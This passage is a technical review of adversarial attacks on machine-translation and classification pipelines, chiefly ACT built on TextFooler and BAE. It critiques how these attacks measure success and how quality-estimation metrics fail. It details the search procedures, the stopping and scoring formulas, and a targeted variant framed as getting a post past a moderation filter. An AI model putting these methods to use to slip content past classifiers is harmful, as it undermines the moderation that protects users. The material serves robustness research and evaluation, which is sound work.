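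COMET, a widely used learned metric, gave the unaltered examples an average score of 0.88. With an unrelated source the average was still 0.84, but with an unrelated reference it dropped to 0.45. XCOMET-XXL, a later model trained to find errors, relied more on the source than COMET did. Its average fell from 0.85 to 0.44 with an unrelated source and to 0.24 with an unrelated reference. A third metric, MetricX, weighted the two about equally for translations out of English but relied more on the reference for translations into English.

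Swapping in an unrelated source sentence is a much cruder change than replacing one word, so the experiment doesn't show how these metrics would score ACT's sentences. But it does suggest leaving out the old reference, because COMET's scores barely changed when the source was unrelated. COMET would therefore probably still penalize a translation for departing from an outdated reference.

Gain and colleagues want quality estimation, which scores a translation directly against its source, to become the main way of judging accuracy. Most researchers now use it only when they have no reference. Gain and colleagues add that a model given the source may still score translations mostly on fluency, so they recommend testing separately whether it uses the source.

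### Quality estimation and a search for difficult text

Quality estimation is convenient for attackers because they can alter the source sentence in any way. The score depends only on the altered sentence x' and its translation T(x'), not on the original sentence.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for harder test texts, needed because strong translators now get nearly identical scores on existing test sets. The search uses Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well translators will handle it. It uses Sentinel's gradients to estimate how replacing each word would change the prediction. It keeps 50 versions of the text at a time, tries 64 replacements on each, and retains the results that look hardest to translate and that a second model still rates as grammatical.

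One version of the method replaces only whole words. The more powerful version has two phases. The first, which can use fragments of words, turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second replaces pieces until a language model assigns the text a high probability. The result was "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

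The alteration leaves nothing of the original message, so it would fail the S criterion of the previous section completely. It is still acceptable for quality estimation, where all that matters is whether the German or Czech translation means that an odd old man insulted Marta.

Kalikman and colleagues applied the methods to 200 English texts and translated the results into five languages with three translation systems. They scored the translations using xCOMET without a reference; a score of 1 means a perfect translation. Thirteen people also rated a sample of 25 originals and their variants from 1 to 5, judging both the English and its translation by NLLB, the weakest of the three systems.

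| Version of the text | xCOMET | Translation quality (human) | Grammar of the English (human) | Plausibility of the English (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Two words replaced by a prompted language model | 0.86 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Whole-word search | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Two-phase search | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

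The search used neither xCOMET nor the translators, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.82 is not simply the result of testing the method with the same models that guided its search. The drop also occurred for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three translators, whose score fell by 0.11.

The human ratings are much less clear. They fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (3.5 to 4.1 for the originals, 3.1 to 3.7 for the two-phase texts). The ratings also differed from xCOMET's scores for the milder methods. On NLLB's translations alone, xCOMET averaged about 0.90 for the originals, 0.81 for the paraphrases and 0.77 for both the prompted versions and the two-phase texts. The raters thought the translations of the paraphrases and the prompted versions were as good as those of the originals. This is a reason to doubt that every fall in the score was a translation error,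 though the raters saw only 25 of each, too few to prove xCOMET wrong.

The appendix adds to the doubt with a control experiment in which Kalikman and colleagues replaced two random words in each text. When the replacements were common words, the average xCOMET score across the same translators and languages was about 0.75, lower than for any of the searches. Random replacement produces a lot of nonsense, and a translation of nonsense will get a low score even if the translator made no mistake.

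Some of the examples from the searches have the same problem. In one text, certain methods "will not mince to people", which NLLB translated into German as the methods not being helpful. Kalikman and colleagues call this a wrong meaning, but it is hard to say what the right one would be. In another example, NLLB obviously failed, leaving out an entire sentence, "His girlfriend outside of the video footage laughed as she took the video", which it had translated correctly before the alteration. A low xCOMET score could come from either kind of case.

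### When the quality score is wrong

A quality-estimation model Q can also be fooled. If its score for T(x') falls, either T mistranslated the altered sentence or Q scored a good translation too low. The same ambiguity arose with the classifier F. An attack that searches for low scores from Q will find Q's errors as well as T's.

Q can also approve bad translations. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs that leading translation systems get wrong, each with a correct human translation. On 911 of these texts, Google Translate passed 1% to 4% of the time, depending on which language model checked the output. Yet the reference-free version of MetricX gave Google's translations 82.8 out of 100 and the human ones 78.9. A reference-free version of COMET scored all 29 machine systems above the human translations.

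Bilingual raters did not share this preference. In a smaller study, before seeing what each text was meant to test, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Google's 39.4. The two metrics also did not reflect improvement. When language models received hints about the difficulty in each text, their pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, while the average MetricX score fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

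The benchmark consists of difficult cases, so metrics will do better on everyday text. But an adversarial test also selects difficult cases, and a metric that fails on such cases is of little use in adversarial testing.

Asking a general-purpose language model to grade translations doesn't solve the problem. Qwen 3.7 Plus gave its own translations 91.6 and the human ones 81.7, though fewer than one in five of its own passed the benchmark's checks. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a judge may overlook an error for the same reason a translator makes it. A model that misses a joke will translate it literally and then fail to flag the translation as wrong.

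Longer texts are even harder to judge. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested metrics on planted errors that show up only across sentences. One French translation mentions Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schroeder, and the next sentence refers to them as "elles", the feminine "they". That sentence is fine by itself, so a metric that scores one sentence at a time can't detect the error. None of the eight metrics tested reliably measured whether a document was coherent, and having a reference could make detection worse. The paper recommends scoring about three sentences at a time, since an error affects the score less in longer passages.

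A tester who uses quality estimation can also score the results with a metric that the search didn't use, and can score a few correct translations of altered sentences to see whether they pass. The tester can use random alterations as a baseline. If these lower the score as much as the attack does, the score alone is not evidence that the attack found anything special.

### Writing a rule for each sentence

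Zouhar and colleagues judge each translation by rules specific to the text instead of a general score. The rules, 1.8 per text on average, describe particular ways of getting the translation wrong. One text in their benchmark is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used "sestra", the usual Czech word for a nurse, which is feminine. The nurses are men, so the rule forbids "sestra" and similar words.

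A language model then checks each translation against each rule. This is easier than judging overall quality because each rule specifies what to look for. For example, a model that would not have noticed the nurses' gender on its own can still find the word "sestra".

The person who submits a text writes both the rules and a correct translation. A text enters the benchmark only if that translation passes and at least eight of ten machine translations fail. A second speaker of the languages then confirms that the test is fair and the errors are serious. The best translator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44% of the final 911 texts, depending on the checker.

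Different checkers ranked the translators in much the same order, and their rankings agreed with human ratings far better than those of general judges or metrics. However, the human ratings covered only six translators and the human translations. Models also showed less bias towards their own output when they had rules to apply, with Gemma 4's bias falling from 27.6% to 8.9%.

Checking costs about a dollar per thousand checks, but writing the rules takes a lot of work. Contributors made ten attempts on average before they had a text that qualified, and the benchmark needed 260 such texts. Language models have so far been poor substitutes for human rule writers. When models wrote their own rules before translating, their pass rate rose only from 7.2% to 12.9%, compared with 89.8% when they were given the human rules. To write a useful rule, a model has to predict the mistake, and a model that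 can predict a mistake will usually avoid it.

The checker also makes mistakes. The human translations should all have passed, and almost all did with four of the six checkers, but about one in ten failed with the other two. An attack that searched for failed checks would eventually find good translations that the checker had wrongly failed.

The main difficulty in an adversarial test is that each rule is written for one sentence, and the attack keeps producing new ones. A tester can get around this by writing a rule about one phrase and forbidding the attack to change that phrase or any words that determine its meaning. In the nurses' sentence, the attack could replace "100m" with "200m" but would have to leave "men's" alone. This resembles the dictionary test of Wu and colleagues, but a rule can require the right sense of a word, which a dictionary can't. For "seguro volveré", a rule could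 require that the translation have the customer promise to come back, and reject any translation that uses "insurance".

A rule of this kind would also have flagged Marian's "light and moving" translation, because "légère" ("light") breaks a requirement that the French describe the film as gloomy. The rule would not flag "sans fin" ("endless") as a translation of "unflinchingly", because it covers only how "bleak" is translated.

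## Aiming the attack at the translator, the pipeline or the classifier

A tester can also try to separate translator errors from classifier errors during the search by limiting which altered sentences the attack accepts. ACT accepts a sentence only if the classifier's label clearly changes and the new translation shares little wording with the old one. A new label probably comes from a translator error if the French has changed a lot, and from a classifier error if it has hardly changed. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also reversed the wording condition to target the classifier, and dropped it to target the whole pipeline.

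### How the search works

ACT runs on TextAttack, an open-source library that builds word-replacement attacks from four parts: a source of candidate words, constraints that rule some of them out, a search method for choosing which words to try, and a goal function that defines a successful attack. Sadrizadeh and colleagues took the candidate words and constraints from two existing attacks on classifiers, TextFooler and BAE. They changed the goal function and the way the search ranks words.

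The search runs as follows:

1. It translates the original sentence and has the classifier score the translation.
2. It deletes each word in turn, translates what is left, and ranks the words by how far a score falls without them.
3. It takes the highest-ranked word and collects possible replacements.
4. It discards replacements that break the constraints.
5. It puts each remaining replacement into the sentence, then translates and classifies the result.
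6. If a version meets the goal, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The attack fails if it runs out of words.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For each word, it considers the 50 nearest words in an embedding space built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with a similarity above 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and a sentence encoder must rate the altered sentence as close enough in meaning to the original. TextFooler never replaces function words such as "the" and "when". If several replacements achieve the attack's goal, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original.

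These limits allow more change in meaning than they seem to. In Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, the encoder compares each new version with the sentence as altered so far, so small changes can add up over several replacements. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* lists a lower word-similarity limit, 0.5, for the version of TextFooler it tested.

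The search is slow. On film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler ran a BERT classifier 166 times per review, and ACT has to translate the text for each run. With two A100 GPUs, the TextFooler version of ACT took 26.54 seconds per sentence, compared with 17.17 seconds without ACT's changes.

BAE takes its candidates from a language model instead, so the replacement has to fit the sentence but need not be a synonym. The only constraint TextAttack lists for BAE is the sentence encoder's rating. In one SST-2 review, "the primitive force of this film seems to bubble up" from the memory of the combatants. The BAE version of ACT changed "force" to "tone" and "memory" to "memories". Marian had translated "bubble up" well as "jaillir", but after these changes it used "s'estomper" ("fade"). The attack hadn't touched "bubble up", so this is clearly a translator error.

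### When the search stops

TextFooler and BAE normally stop as soon as the label changes. ACT continues until the altered sentence meets two conditions:

sim(T(x), T(x')) < 0.4

max(w'_i) − w'_z > 2, where i is any class other than z

In the first condition, sim is the BLEU score between the two translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, z is the correct class of the original sentence, and w'_i is the classifier's logit for class i on T(x'). The highest logit among the wrong classes must therefore exceed the correct class's logit by more than 2.

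With two classes, a margin of 2 means that the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of about 88%, since e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88. This rules out labels that flip only because the two logits were nearly equal. A tester should also leave out reviews that the classifier got badly wrong before the attack, because they already meet the margin condition and the attack would only have to change the wording of the translation.

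Sadrizadeh and colleagues also tried replacing BLEU with BLEURT-20, a learned metric that agrees better with human judgments. The attack succeeded more often but took 83.18 seconds per sentence.

### Which words to replace first

Ordinary TextFooler ranks a word by how much the classifier's score for the correct class falls when the word is deleted. ACT adds the translation to the score:

S(x') = w'_z + α · sim(T(x), T(x'))

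The search tries to lower this score. The constant α, set to 3, determines how much a change in the translation counts compared with a change in the logit. The original translation has a similarity of 1 to itself, so deleting a word lowers the score by

(fall in the logit) + α · (1 − sim(T(x), T(x')))

ACT's S is unrelated to the S of Michel and colleagues, which evaluates a finished attack. ACT's S guides the search, leaves out source similarity and has no threshold. The attacker wants it to be low.

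To see what α does, suppose that the full sentence has a logit of 3.0 for the correct class. Deleting word A lowers the logit to 1.5 but hardly changes the translation, leaving a similarity of 0.9. Deleting word B lowers the logit only to 2.4 but changes most of the translation, leaving a similarity of 0.4. The score then falls by these amounts:

| Deleted word | α = 0 | α = 3 | α = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
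| A | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 2.4 | −3.6 |

At α = 0 the score depends only on the logit, so the search tries A first. At α = 3 it tries B first, because B gets 0.6 for the logit and 1.8 for the translation. The order switches at α = 1.8. A negative α penalises any change in the translation, so at α = −7 deleting B raises the score by 3.6 and the search tries A first again.

Word B is a sensible place to look for a translator error, since much of the translation depends on it. But a large change in the translation can also be correct. For instance, replacing a masculine French noun with a feminine one can change the article and several adjectives.

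### Three targets

ACT looks for translator errors that affect the classifier's output, so it requires both a changed class and a dissimilar translation, and ranks words with α = 3. The pipeline objective requires only a changed class, so it doesn't need the similarity term, which corresponds to α = 0.

An attack on the classifier should barely change the translation. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore required the class to change and the similarity to be above 0.8, with α = −7. They say this version may have no practical use, but it shows whether the similarity condition can steer the attack. The table gives the results for the TextFooler version on SST-2 reviews that Marian translated into French.

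| Target | Required translation similarity | Success rate | BLEU between the two translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | None | 95.61% | 59.08 |
| Classifier | Above 0.8 | 57.55% | 71.92 |
| Translator | Below 0.4 | 40.23% | 29.66 |

The steering works, in that translations change most when the attack targets the translator and least when it targets the classifier. But some average BLEU scores fall outside the limits the attacks set. The attack on the classifier required a BLEU above 80 (on the table's scale of 0 to 100) but averaged 71.92, and the BAE version of the translator attack required a BLEU below 40 but averaged 45.72. Either these averages include sentences that never met the conditions, or Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed BLEU differently for the final results.

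The success rates also can't be compared directly. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran another version of ACT that stops once the label changes, which makes its objective nearly the same as the pipeline attack's. Its BLEU was 58.16, close to the pipeline attack's 59.08, but its success rate was 28.12%, compared with 95.61% for the pipeline attack. The most likely explanation is that a held-out classifier scored the ACT version, while the classifier under attack scored the pipeline attack. The higher figure is relevant to an operator who uses that particular classifier, but it is weak evidence of how often the translator fails.

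### Aiming for a chosen class

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, such as one that gets a post past a moderation filter. ACT can do this with a different margin condition, where t is the chosen class:

w'_t − max(w'_i) > 2, where i is any class other than t

With two classes, this is the same condition as before, because the only wrong class is the chosen one. With more classes it is stricter, because the chosen class must beat every other class by 2, whereas the ordinary version only requires some wrong class to beat the correct class by 2.

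Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested it on AG's News, a set of news items sorted into World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. When the chosen class was World, the success rate was 11.20%, about half the 22.84% when any wrong class counted as success. The translations changed by about the same amount in both cases, with BLEU scores of 24.57 and 25.62.

### The three baseline attacks

The three baselines are white-box attacks that use the translator's gradients, which measure how a small change in a word's embedding would affect the translator's error. Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack uses these gradients to pick the most damaging replacement.

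*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) searches every position in the sentence at once. The attack adds an adjustment to each word's embedding and looks for adjustments that produce the desired output. A penalty called group lasso pushes most of the adjustments to exactly zero, so only a few words change. After each step, the attack moves every adjusted embedding to the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues also tried doing this only at the end, but the result can be far from any real word, and none of their attacks on 100 texts produced the desired output. Seq2Sick was designed to change every word of the output or to insert chosen keywords, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted it to cause general damage.

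*TransFool* minimises a sum of three terms. The first makes the correct translation less likely, the second keeps the words close to the originals, and the third keeps the sentence fluent according to a language model. The attack measures how close two words are in a language model's embedding space because the translator's own embeddings represent meaning poorly.

These attacks damage translations much more often than they change their class. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half. On news sentences that Marian translated into French, the nearest-neighbour attack succeeded 36.24% of the time and Seq2Sick 28.11%. On the SST-2 reviews, the nearest-neighbour attack changed the class of only 8.95% of translations, and Seq2Sick 2.14%.

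Some of the damage also comes from the attack changing the source text rather than from translation errors. For example, Seq2Sick changed "also sought to continue its discussions" to "alsoility to continue its fossil", and Marian's German translation correctly mentions fossils.

### Results on three datasets

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian on translation from English into French and German, and mBART50 on translation into French. The sentences came from AG's News and two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR. The table shows the success rates against Marian.

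| Attack | SST-2, French | SST-2, German | MR, French | MR, German | AG's News, French | AG's News, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour words | 8.95% | 12.08% | 8.78% | 13.00% | 2.02% | 2.65% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.14% | 2.71% | 3.80% | 3.00% | – | – |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 12.35% | 10.56% | 14.63% | 3.30% | 3.43% |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% | 40.84% | 36.37% | 26.50% | 22.84% | 18.36% |
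| ACT with BAE | 38.08% | 31.61% | 31.64% | 21.00% | 7.58% | 7.19% |

ACT outperforms the baselines in every comparison, but they weren't designed to change the class. Their constraints also differ from ACT's, and TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing attacks whose constraints differ. A higher success rate can come from a better search, better candidate words or looser constraints. The version of ACT that stops when the label changes is a fairer baseline because it uses the same candidate words and constraints. It succeeds 28.12% of the time on SST-2 in French. By that comparison, ACT's two conditions add about 12 percentage points rather than 30.

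The BAE version changes the English less than the TextFooler version, which may partly explain its lower success rate. On SST-2, it replaced 15.16% of the words, compared with 21.19% for TextFooler, and the altered sentences were more fluent.

AG's News was the hardest dataset for every attack. Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that its four classes are the reason, but four classes also give the attack three wrong labels to aim for instead of one. Text length is at least as likely an explanation. The news items average 43 words, against 17 for SST-2, so they contain more clues to the topic, and the attack may have to remove several. Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. TextFooler had to replace 22.0% of the words in AG's News to fool a BERT classifier, but only 16.7% in MR.

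mBART50 produced one of the clearest translator errors. An SST-2 review complains that "the notion that bombing buildings is the funniest thing in the world" goes unexamined "in this startlingly unfunny comedy". The BAE version of ACT changed only "thing" to "one". mBART50 then wrote that the notion is thoroughly examined ("tout à fait étudiée") in a surprisingly fun comedy ("étonnamment fun").

### What each stopping condition adds

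Sadrizadeh and colleagues also tested the two stopping conditions separately, again using TextFooler on SST-2 and Marian's French translations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a large increase is a sign of unnatural English.

| Stopping rule | Success rate | BLEU between the two translations | Source similarity | Relative increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
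| Label changes | 28.12% | 58.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Logit margin above 2 | 37.70% | 52.19 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Translation similarity below 0.4 | 36.19% | 31.90 | 0.85 | 1.83 |
| Both conditions | 40.23% | 29.66 | 0.84 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain in success comes from the margin, which on its own raises the rate by 9.58 points. Adding the similarity condition raises it by only another 2.53 points but lowers BLEU from 52.19 to 29.66. The attack continues until BLEU is low, so the low average is partly a result of its design. Sadrizadeh and colleagues nevertheless treat it as evidence that ACT affects the translator more than earlier attacks do.

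The baselines provide better evidence because they were not required to change the class. When they did, the translation had usually changed more. For TransFool's attacks on mBART50 with SST-2 reviews, BLEU averaged 43.73 overall and 37.18 when the class changed. For the nearest-neighbour attack on MR reviews, the figures were 45.69 and 32.13. This supports a link between the class of a translation and its wording, but a larger change to the English could produce the same pattern.

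The English changes more under ACT's conditions. Source similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.84, and the increase in perplexity more than doubles. An attack that has to continue after the label first changes will replace more words, and each replacement may change the meaning. The conditions may therefore remove some classifier errors but add more sentences whose correct translation belongs to another class. The success rate includes both kinds of case, so it can't show whether the conditions help overall.

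### How low BLEU falls without any mistake

ACT with TextFooler replaces about a fifth of the words, or three to four in an average SST-2 review. Suppose the translator makes no mistakes and each replacement changes exactly one word in a 17-word translation. Changing one word in the middle lowers BLEU to 0.83, changing two that are well apart lowers it to 0.64, and changing three lowers it to 0.41. A fourth change takes the score well below 0.4. The attack can therefore meet its similarity condition against a perfect translator just by replacing enough words.

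This doesn't mean that it usually does. TransFool replaces almost as many words as ACT (20.86% against 21.19%), but its BLEU score is 44.90, compared with 29.66 for ACT. ACT's replacements seem to disturb the translation more, though ACT also selects replacements for that effect.

In short reviews, two changed words are enough. Marian translated the "solidly entertaining" film as "un petit film très divertissant" and, after the change to "goofy", as "un petit film complètement dégueulasse". The BLEU score between the two translations is about 0.32 with the usual smoothing. A good translation, such as "un petit film vraiment loufoque" ("a really zany little film"), would get the same score because it replaces the same two words and keeps the rest.

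The translation of "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", which Sadrizadeh and colleagues give as an example of a classifier error, would also have met the condition. If the classifier's margin was above 2, ACT would have counted it as a success against the translator.

The condition for attacking the classifier has the opposite weakness. mBART50 originally called the comedy about bombing buildings "étonnamment peu amusante" ("surprisingly unfunny"). If it had dropped only "peu", the translation would have called the comedy "surprisingly funny", but BLEU would still be about 0.89. This would meet the condition, although the mistake would be the translator's and the classifier would be right to change the label. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example in German, where changing "hilft" to "verhaftet" turns a policeman who helps protesters into one who arrests them.

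A translation can also meet neither condition. At a similarity of 0.6, it is too close to the original for the translator attack and too different for the classifier attack, whatever caused the label to change.

### What the attack changes in the English

Some of ACT's published successes are translator errors of the kind such a test should find. One SST-2 review calls a film "one of the more irritating cartoons you will see this, or any, year". The attack changed "irritating" to "distasteful", which keeps the review negative, but Marian's German translation has "geschmackvollsten", or "most tasteful".

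In other examples, the attack's own edit contributes more to the label change. One review says that "williams absolutely nails" a character's strangeness. Even before the attack, Marian mistranslated "nails" as "clous", the metal kind, but the classifier still labelled the French positive. The attack changed "absolutely" to "too", Marian translated that as "trop", and the label became negative. Sadrizadeh and colleagues point out that "trop" conveys a negative sentiment, but it is also the normal French word for "too", so the new label probably came from the word the attack put in rather than from the earlier mistranslation.

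In an AG's News item about the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, the attack changed "a set of pretrial hearings" to "a games of pretrial hearings". The translator rendered this in French as "un jeu d'audiences préliminaires" and left out the opening, including the reference to the scandal. The classifier then moved the story from World to Sports. No reader would take a story about hearings at a military base for sports news, so the attack, the translator and the classifier all contributed to the error.

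A serious translation error may also have nothing to do with the new label. In a Business item about cuts to air traffic in Chicago, the attack changed "37 flights" to "37 boeing", and Marian translated "boeing" as "sangliers", or wild boar. The classifier's label changed from Business to World. The mistranslation seems unlikely to have caused this, and the attack had also removed the airport's name from the headline, which is another possible cause.

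Newer attacks on translators still measure success this way. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels, one for each possible translation. It reports that attacks on the Baidu, Ali and Google translators caused relative falls of up to 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF. No classifier is involved, so classifier errors can't inflate the result, but changes to the source text's meaning still can.

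ACT could instead keep its class condition and replace the similarity condition with a quality-estimation score that compares T(x') with x'. The score would also be wrong sometimes, but it would measure how well T(x') translates x'. The correct French for "melancholy and upsetting" should score well, so the search would reject it and keep looking. Translating "bleak and upsetting" as "light and moving" should score badly and count as a success.

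## Testing automatically which component failed

After an attack produces altered sentences, a tester can rerun them with one part of the pipeline changed. If a second classifier gives the translation its original label, the first classifier was probably wrong. If a better translation restores the original label, the translator probably failed. These reruns take little human effort, so a tester can run them on every sentence in a test, but they sometimes point to the wrong component.

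### Scoring with a second classifier

ACT uses one classifier to guide its search and a held-out classifier to score the results. In the French experiments, the guiding classifier is a fine-tuned GPT-2 model and the held-out one is a fine-tuned BERT model. Because the search follows the guiding classifier's logits, it finds that classifier's mistakes along with the translator's. The held-out classifier has somewhat different weaknesses, so it will correctly label many of the translations that the guiding classifier misclassified, and these won't count as successes.

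Two of ACT's results suggest how many apparent successes a held-out classifier removes. The version that stops as soon as the label changes succeeded 28.12% of the time, and the pipeline attack 95.61%. The two attacks had nearly the same goals and effect on the translations, and the same source similarity (0.89). They therefore probably produced much the same sentences, with the held-out classifier scoring the first attack and the guiding classifier scoring the second.

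This is an inference, because Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't state which classifier produced the 95.61%. The attack's code on GitHub, sssadrizadeh's *ACT*, is consistent with it. One command runs the search and saves the altered sentences to a file, which a separate script then scores. A tester could therefore score the same sentences with either classifier, but the instructions don't specify which one scored the pipeline attack.

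If the inference is right, only about 29% of the successes against the guiding classifier (28.12 / 95.61) also changed the held-out classifier's label. In the other 71%, the two classifiers gave the same French text opposite labels, so one of them was wrong. The guiding classifier was probably wrong in most of these cases, because the search had selected for its errors.

### Weaknesses that both classifiers share

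ACT's two classifiers learned from the same translated reviews, so they may make the same errors, which held-out scoring can't remove. For example, if a neutral French word happens to appear mostly in negative training reviews, both may learn to treat it as criticism.

The shared training text can hide translator errors too. This may be why the classifier still labelled a review positive after Marian had translated "nails" as "clous", the metal kind. If Marian made the same mistake in the training reviews, the classifier may have learned to treat "clous" as praise. The translation would confuse a French reader, but the label doesn't change, so the test records no error.

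Altered texts that fool one classifier can also fool others when no translator is involved. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models for text and images, tested alterations built against one model, Jev, unchanged on five others. On 50 SST-2 reviews, at least one alteration fooled Jev for 93.9% of the reviews it had originally labelled correctly. For the other five models, the figure ranged from 64.6% to 77.6%.

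Many of these transfers were not shared mistakes. When the benchmark counted only the alterations that passed a check on whether the original label still applied, the rates for the five other models fell to between 16.7% and 38.8%. At least half of the apparent transfer therefore came from alterations that failed the check. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, every good classifier should change its label, so their agreement is not evidence of an error.

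The sample is small, and these rates are higher than they would be for a single altered sentence because a review counted as a success if any of its several alterations worked. They still show that a held-out classifier can change its label quite often without any translation error, so ACT's 28.12% is not by itself evidence that Marian failed on 28% of the reviews.

A tester can measure the overlap between two classifiers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability. Applied here, it is the share of sentences fooling the guiding classifier that also fool the held-out one. Suppose an attack on 1,000 reviews fools the guiding classifier 600 times, and 150 of those sentences also fool the held-out classifier. The transfer rate is 150/600, or 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 reviews would give 15%, but that figure also depends on the strength of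 the attack. If a weaker attack fooled the guiding classifier only 300 times and a quarter of those sentences transferred, the figure would drop to 7.5%, even though the classifiers were just as alike.

ACT's attack on the classifier alone would suit this measurement because it is designed to leave the translation almost unchanged. The held-out classifier should give most of those translations their old label. If it often agreed with the guiding classifier instead, the tester would have reason to distrust its labels for the attacks on the translator. Some agreement would be correct, though, because even a small change in the French can reverse its meaning.

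### Two guiding classifiers, or a different one

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also varied the classifiers that guide the search. The table gives results for the TextFooler version of ACT on SST-2 reviews that Marian translated into French.

| Guiding classifier | Success rate | BLEU between the two translations | Source similarity | Relative increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fine-tuned on the translated reviews | 40.23% | 29.66 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
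| Two together | 46.03% | 27.12 | 0.83 | 2.21 |
| One, off the shelf | 31.78% | 28.98 | 0.86 | 1.73 |

The attack succeeds more often with two guiding classifiers than with one. Success is measured on a separate classifier that the search doesn't use. A sentence that exploits a quirk of one guiding classifier will usually fail against the other, so the search has to find one that fools both, and such a sentence is more likely to fool the separate classifier too.

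Sadrizadeh and colleagues recommend using several classifiers to make the labels more reliable and keep the attack aimed at the translator. The higher rate only weakly supports this, because it would also rise if the search found more weaknesses that all the classifiers share, or changed the meaning of more sentences. The English did change slightly more with two guiding classifiers. They don't say which classifier they added, and if it was the BERT model that normally does the scoring, the 46.03% isn't a held-out result.

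They attribute the off-the-shelf classifier's lower rate to its lower accuracy (83.72%, compared with 88.88% for the usual guiding classifier). Another possible reason is that they did not fine-tune it on Marian's translations of the training reviews, so it probably shares fewer weaknesses with the held-out classifier. In that case, 31.78% would be the better estimate, and part of the 40.23% would come from errors that the two fine-tuned classifiers share. The attack also changed the English less with this classifier, which could lower the rate.

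A tester could separate these explanations by training two guiding classifiers to the same accuracy, one on the translated reviews and one on reviews written in French. If the second produced a clearly lower success rate under the same limits on the English text, shared training data would be the likely cause.

### Label changes without an attack

A tester also needs to know how often labels are wrong or unstable without an attack. The simplest control is the French classifiers' accuracy on unaltered text. Both classifiers scored around 90% on SST-2 and above 93% on AG's News, but only 81.33% and 84.43% on MR, where the held-out classifier mislabelled almost one review in six.

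These errors inflate the success rate if the tester counts every wrong label after the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) avoids this by counting only images that the detector under test classified correctly beforehand. ACT's scoring presumably does something similar, because otherwise an attack that did nothing would have scored about 9% on SST-2, and Seq2Sick scored only 2.14%.

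Excluding the initial errors still leaves some correct labels that change easily. To measure how common they are, a tester can replace each review with a harmless paraphrase, run it through the pipeline and count how often the label changes. *DecisionRobust* keeps a paraphrase control of this kind separate from its attack results. It does the same with a second control, which reruns the unaltered input to detect systems whose output varies between runs.

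One paraphrase per review is not enough, because an attack tries many rewordings. If each harmless rewording had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, an attack that tried 100 of them would flip the label at least once for 87% of reviews (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The true figure would be lower because substitutes for the same few words have similar effects, but a search can still find many label changes by luck. A fairer control is to generate as many paraphrases of each review as the attack tries, use the guiding classifier to pick the one nearest to a changed label, and score only that one with the held-out classifier.

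Paraphrasing the source doesn't show how much sentiment the translator loses on ordinary text. A tester can measure this with a single classifier by translating the text into another language and back, then classifying the original and the result. Poncelas and colleagues did this with customer feedback, using English as the intermediate language.

| Feedback language | Original text | English translation, English classifier | Translated to English and back |
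|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Spanish | 85.6% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Japanese | 81.6% | 65.9% | 72.6% |

With the classifier held fixed, round-trip translation lowered accuracy by less than one point in French and Spanish. Most of the larger drop in English therefore seems to come from the English classifier, which was the weakest of the four on original text. In Japanese, round-trip translation lowered accuracy by nine points, so translation itself was a considerable source of error.

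The small drops don't mean the translations were good. Poncelas and colleagues point out that translation can also make a text easier to classify, by replacing informal words with common ones. One French customer wrote that the neighbourhood was "pas très sympa" ("not very nice"), and the round trip changed "sympa" to "agréable", a word that appears about 13 times as often in one of the translators' training datasets. These gains can cancel out losses elsewhere, such as the "insurance" error in "seguro volveré", which survived the trip back into Spanish.

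The loss also depends on what the classifier detects. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) used small language models to translate texts into another language and back, then classified the emotions in them. In the worst configurations, the score for desire fell by 21.8 percentage points, for fear by 17.5 and for anger by 15.7. Gratitude, curiosity and several other emotions never lost more than 5 points. Those worst cases usually combined Polish with an older BERT classifier, so translation alone can't explain them. A control measured on film sentiment would be a poor guide to the loss in a pipeline that detects threats or anger.

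### Replacing the translation

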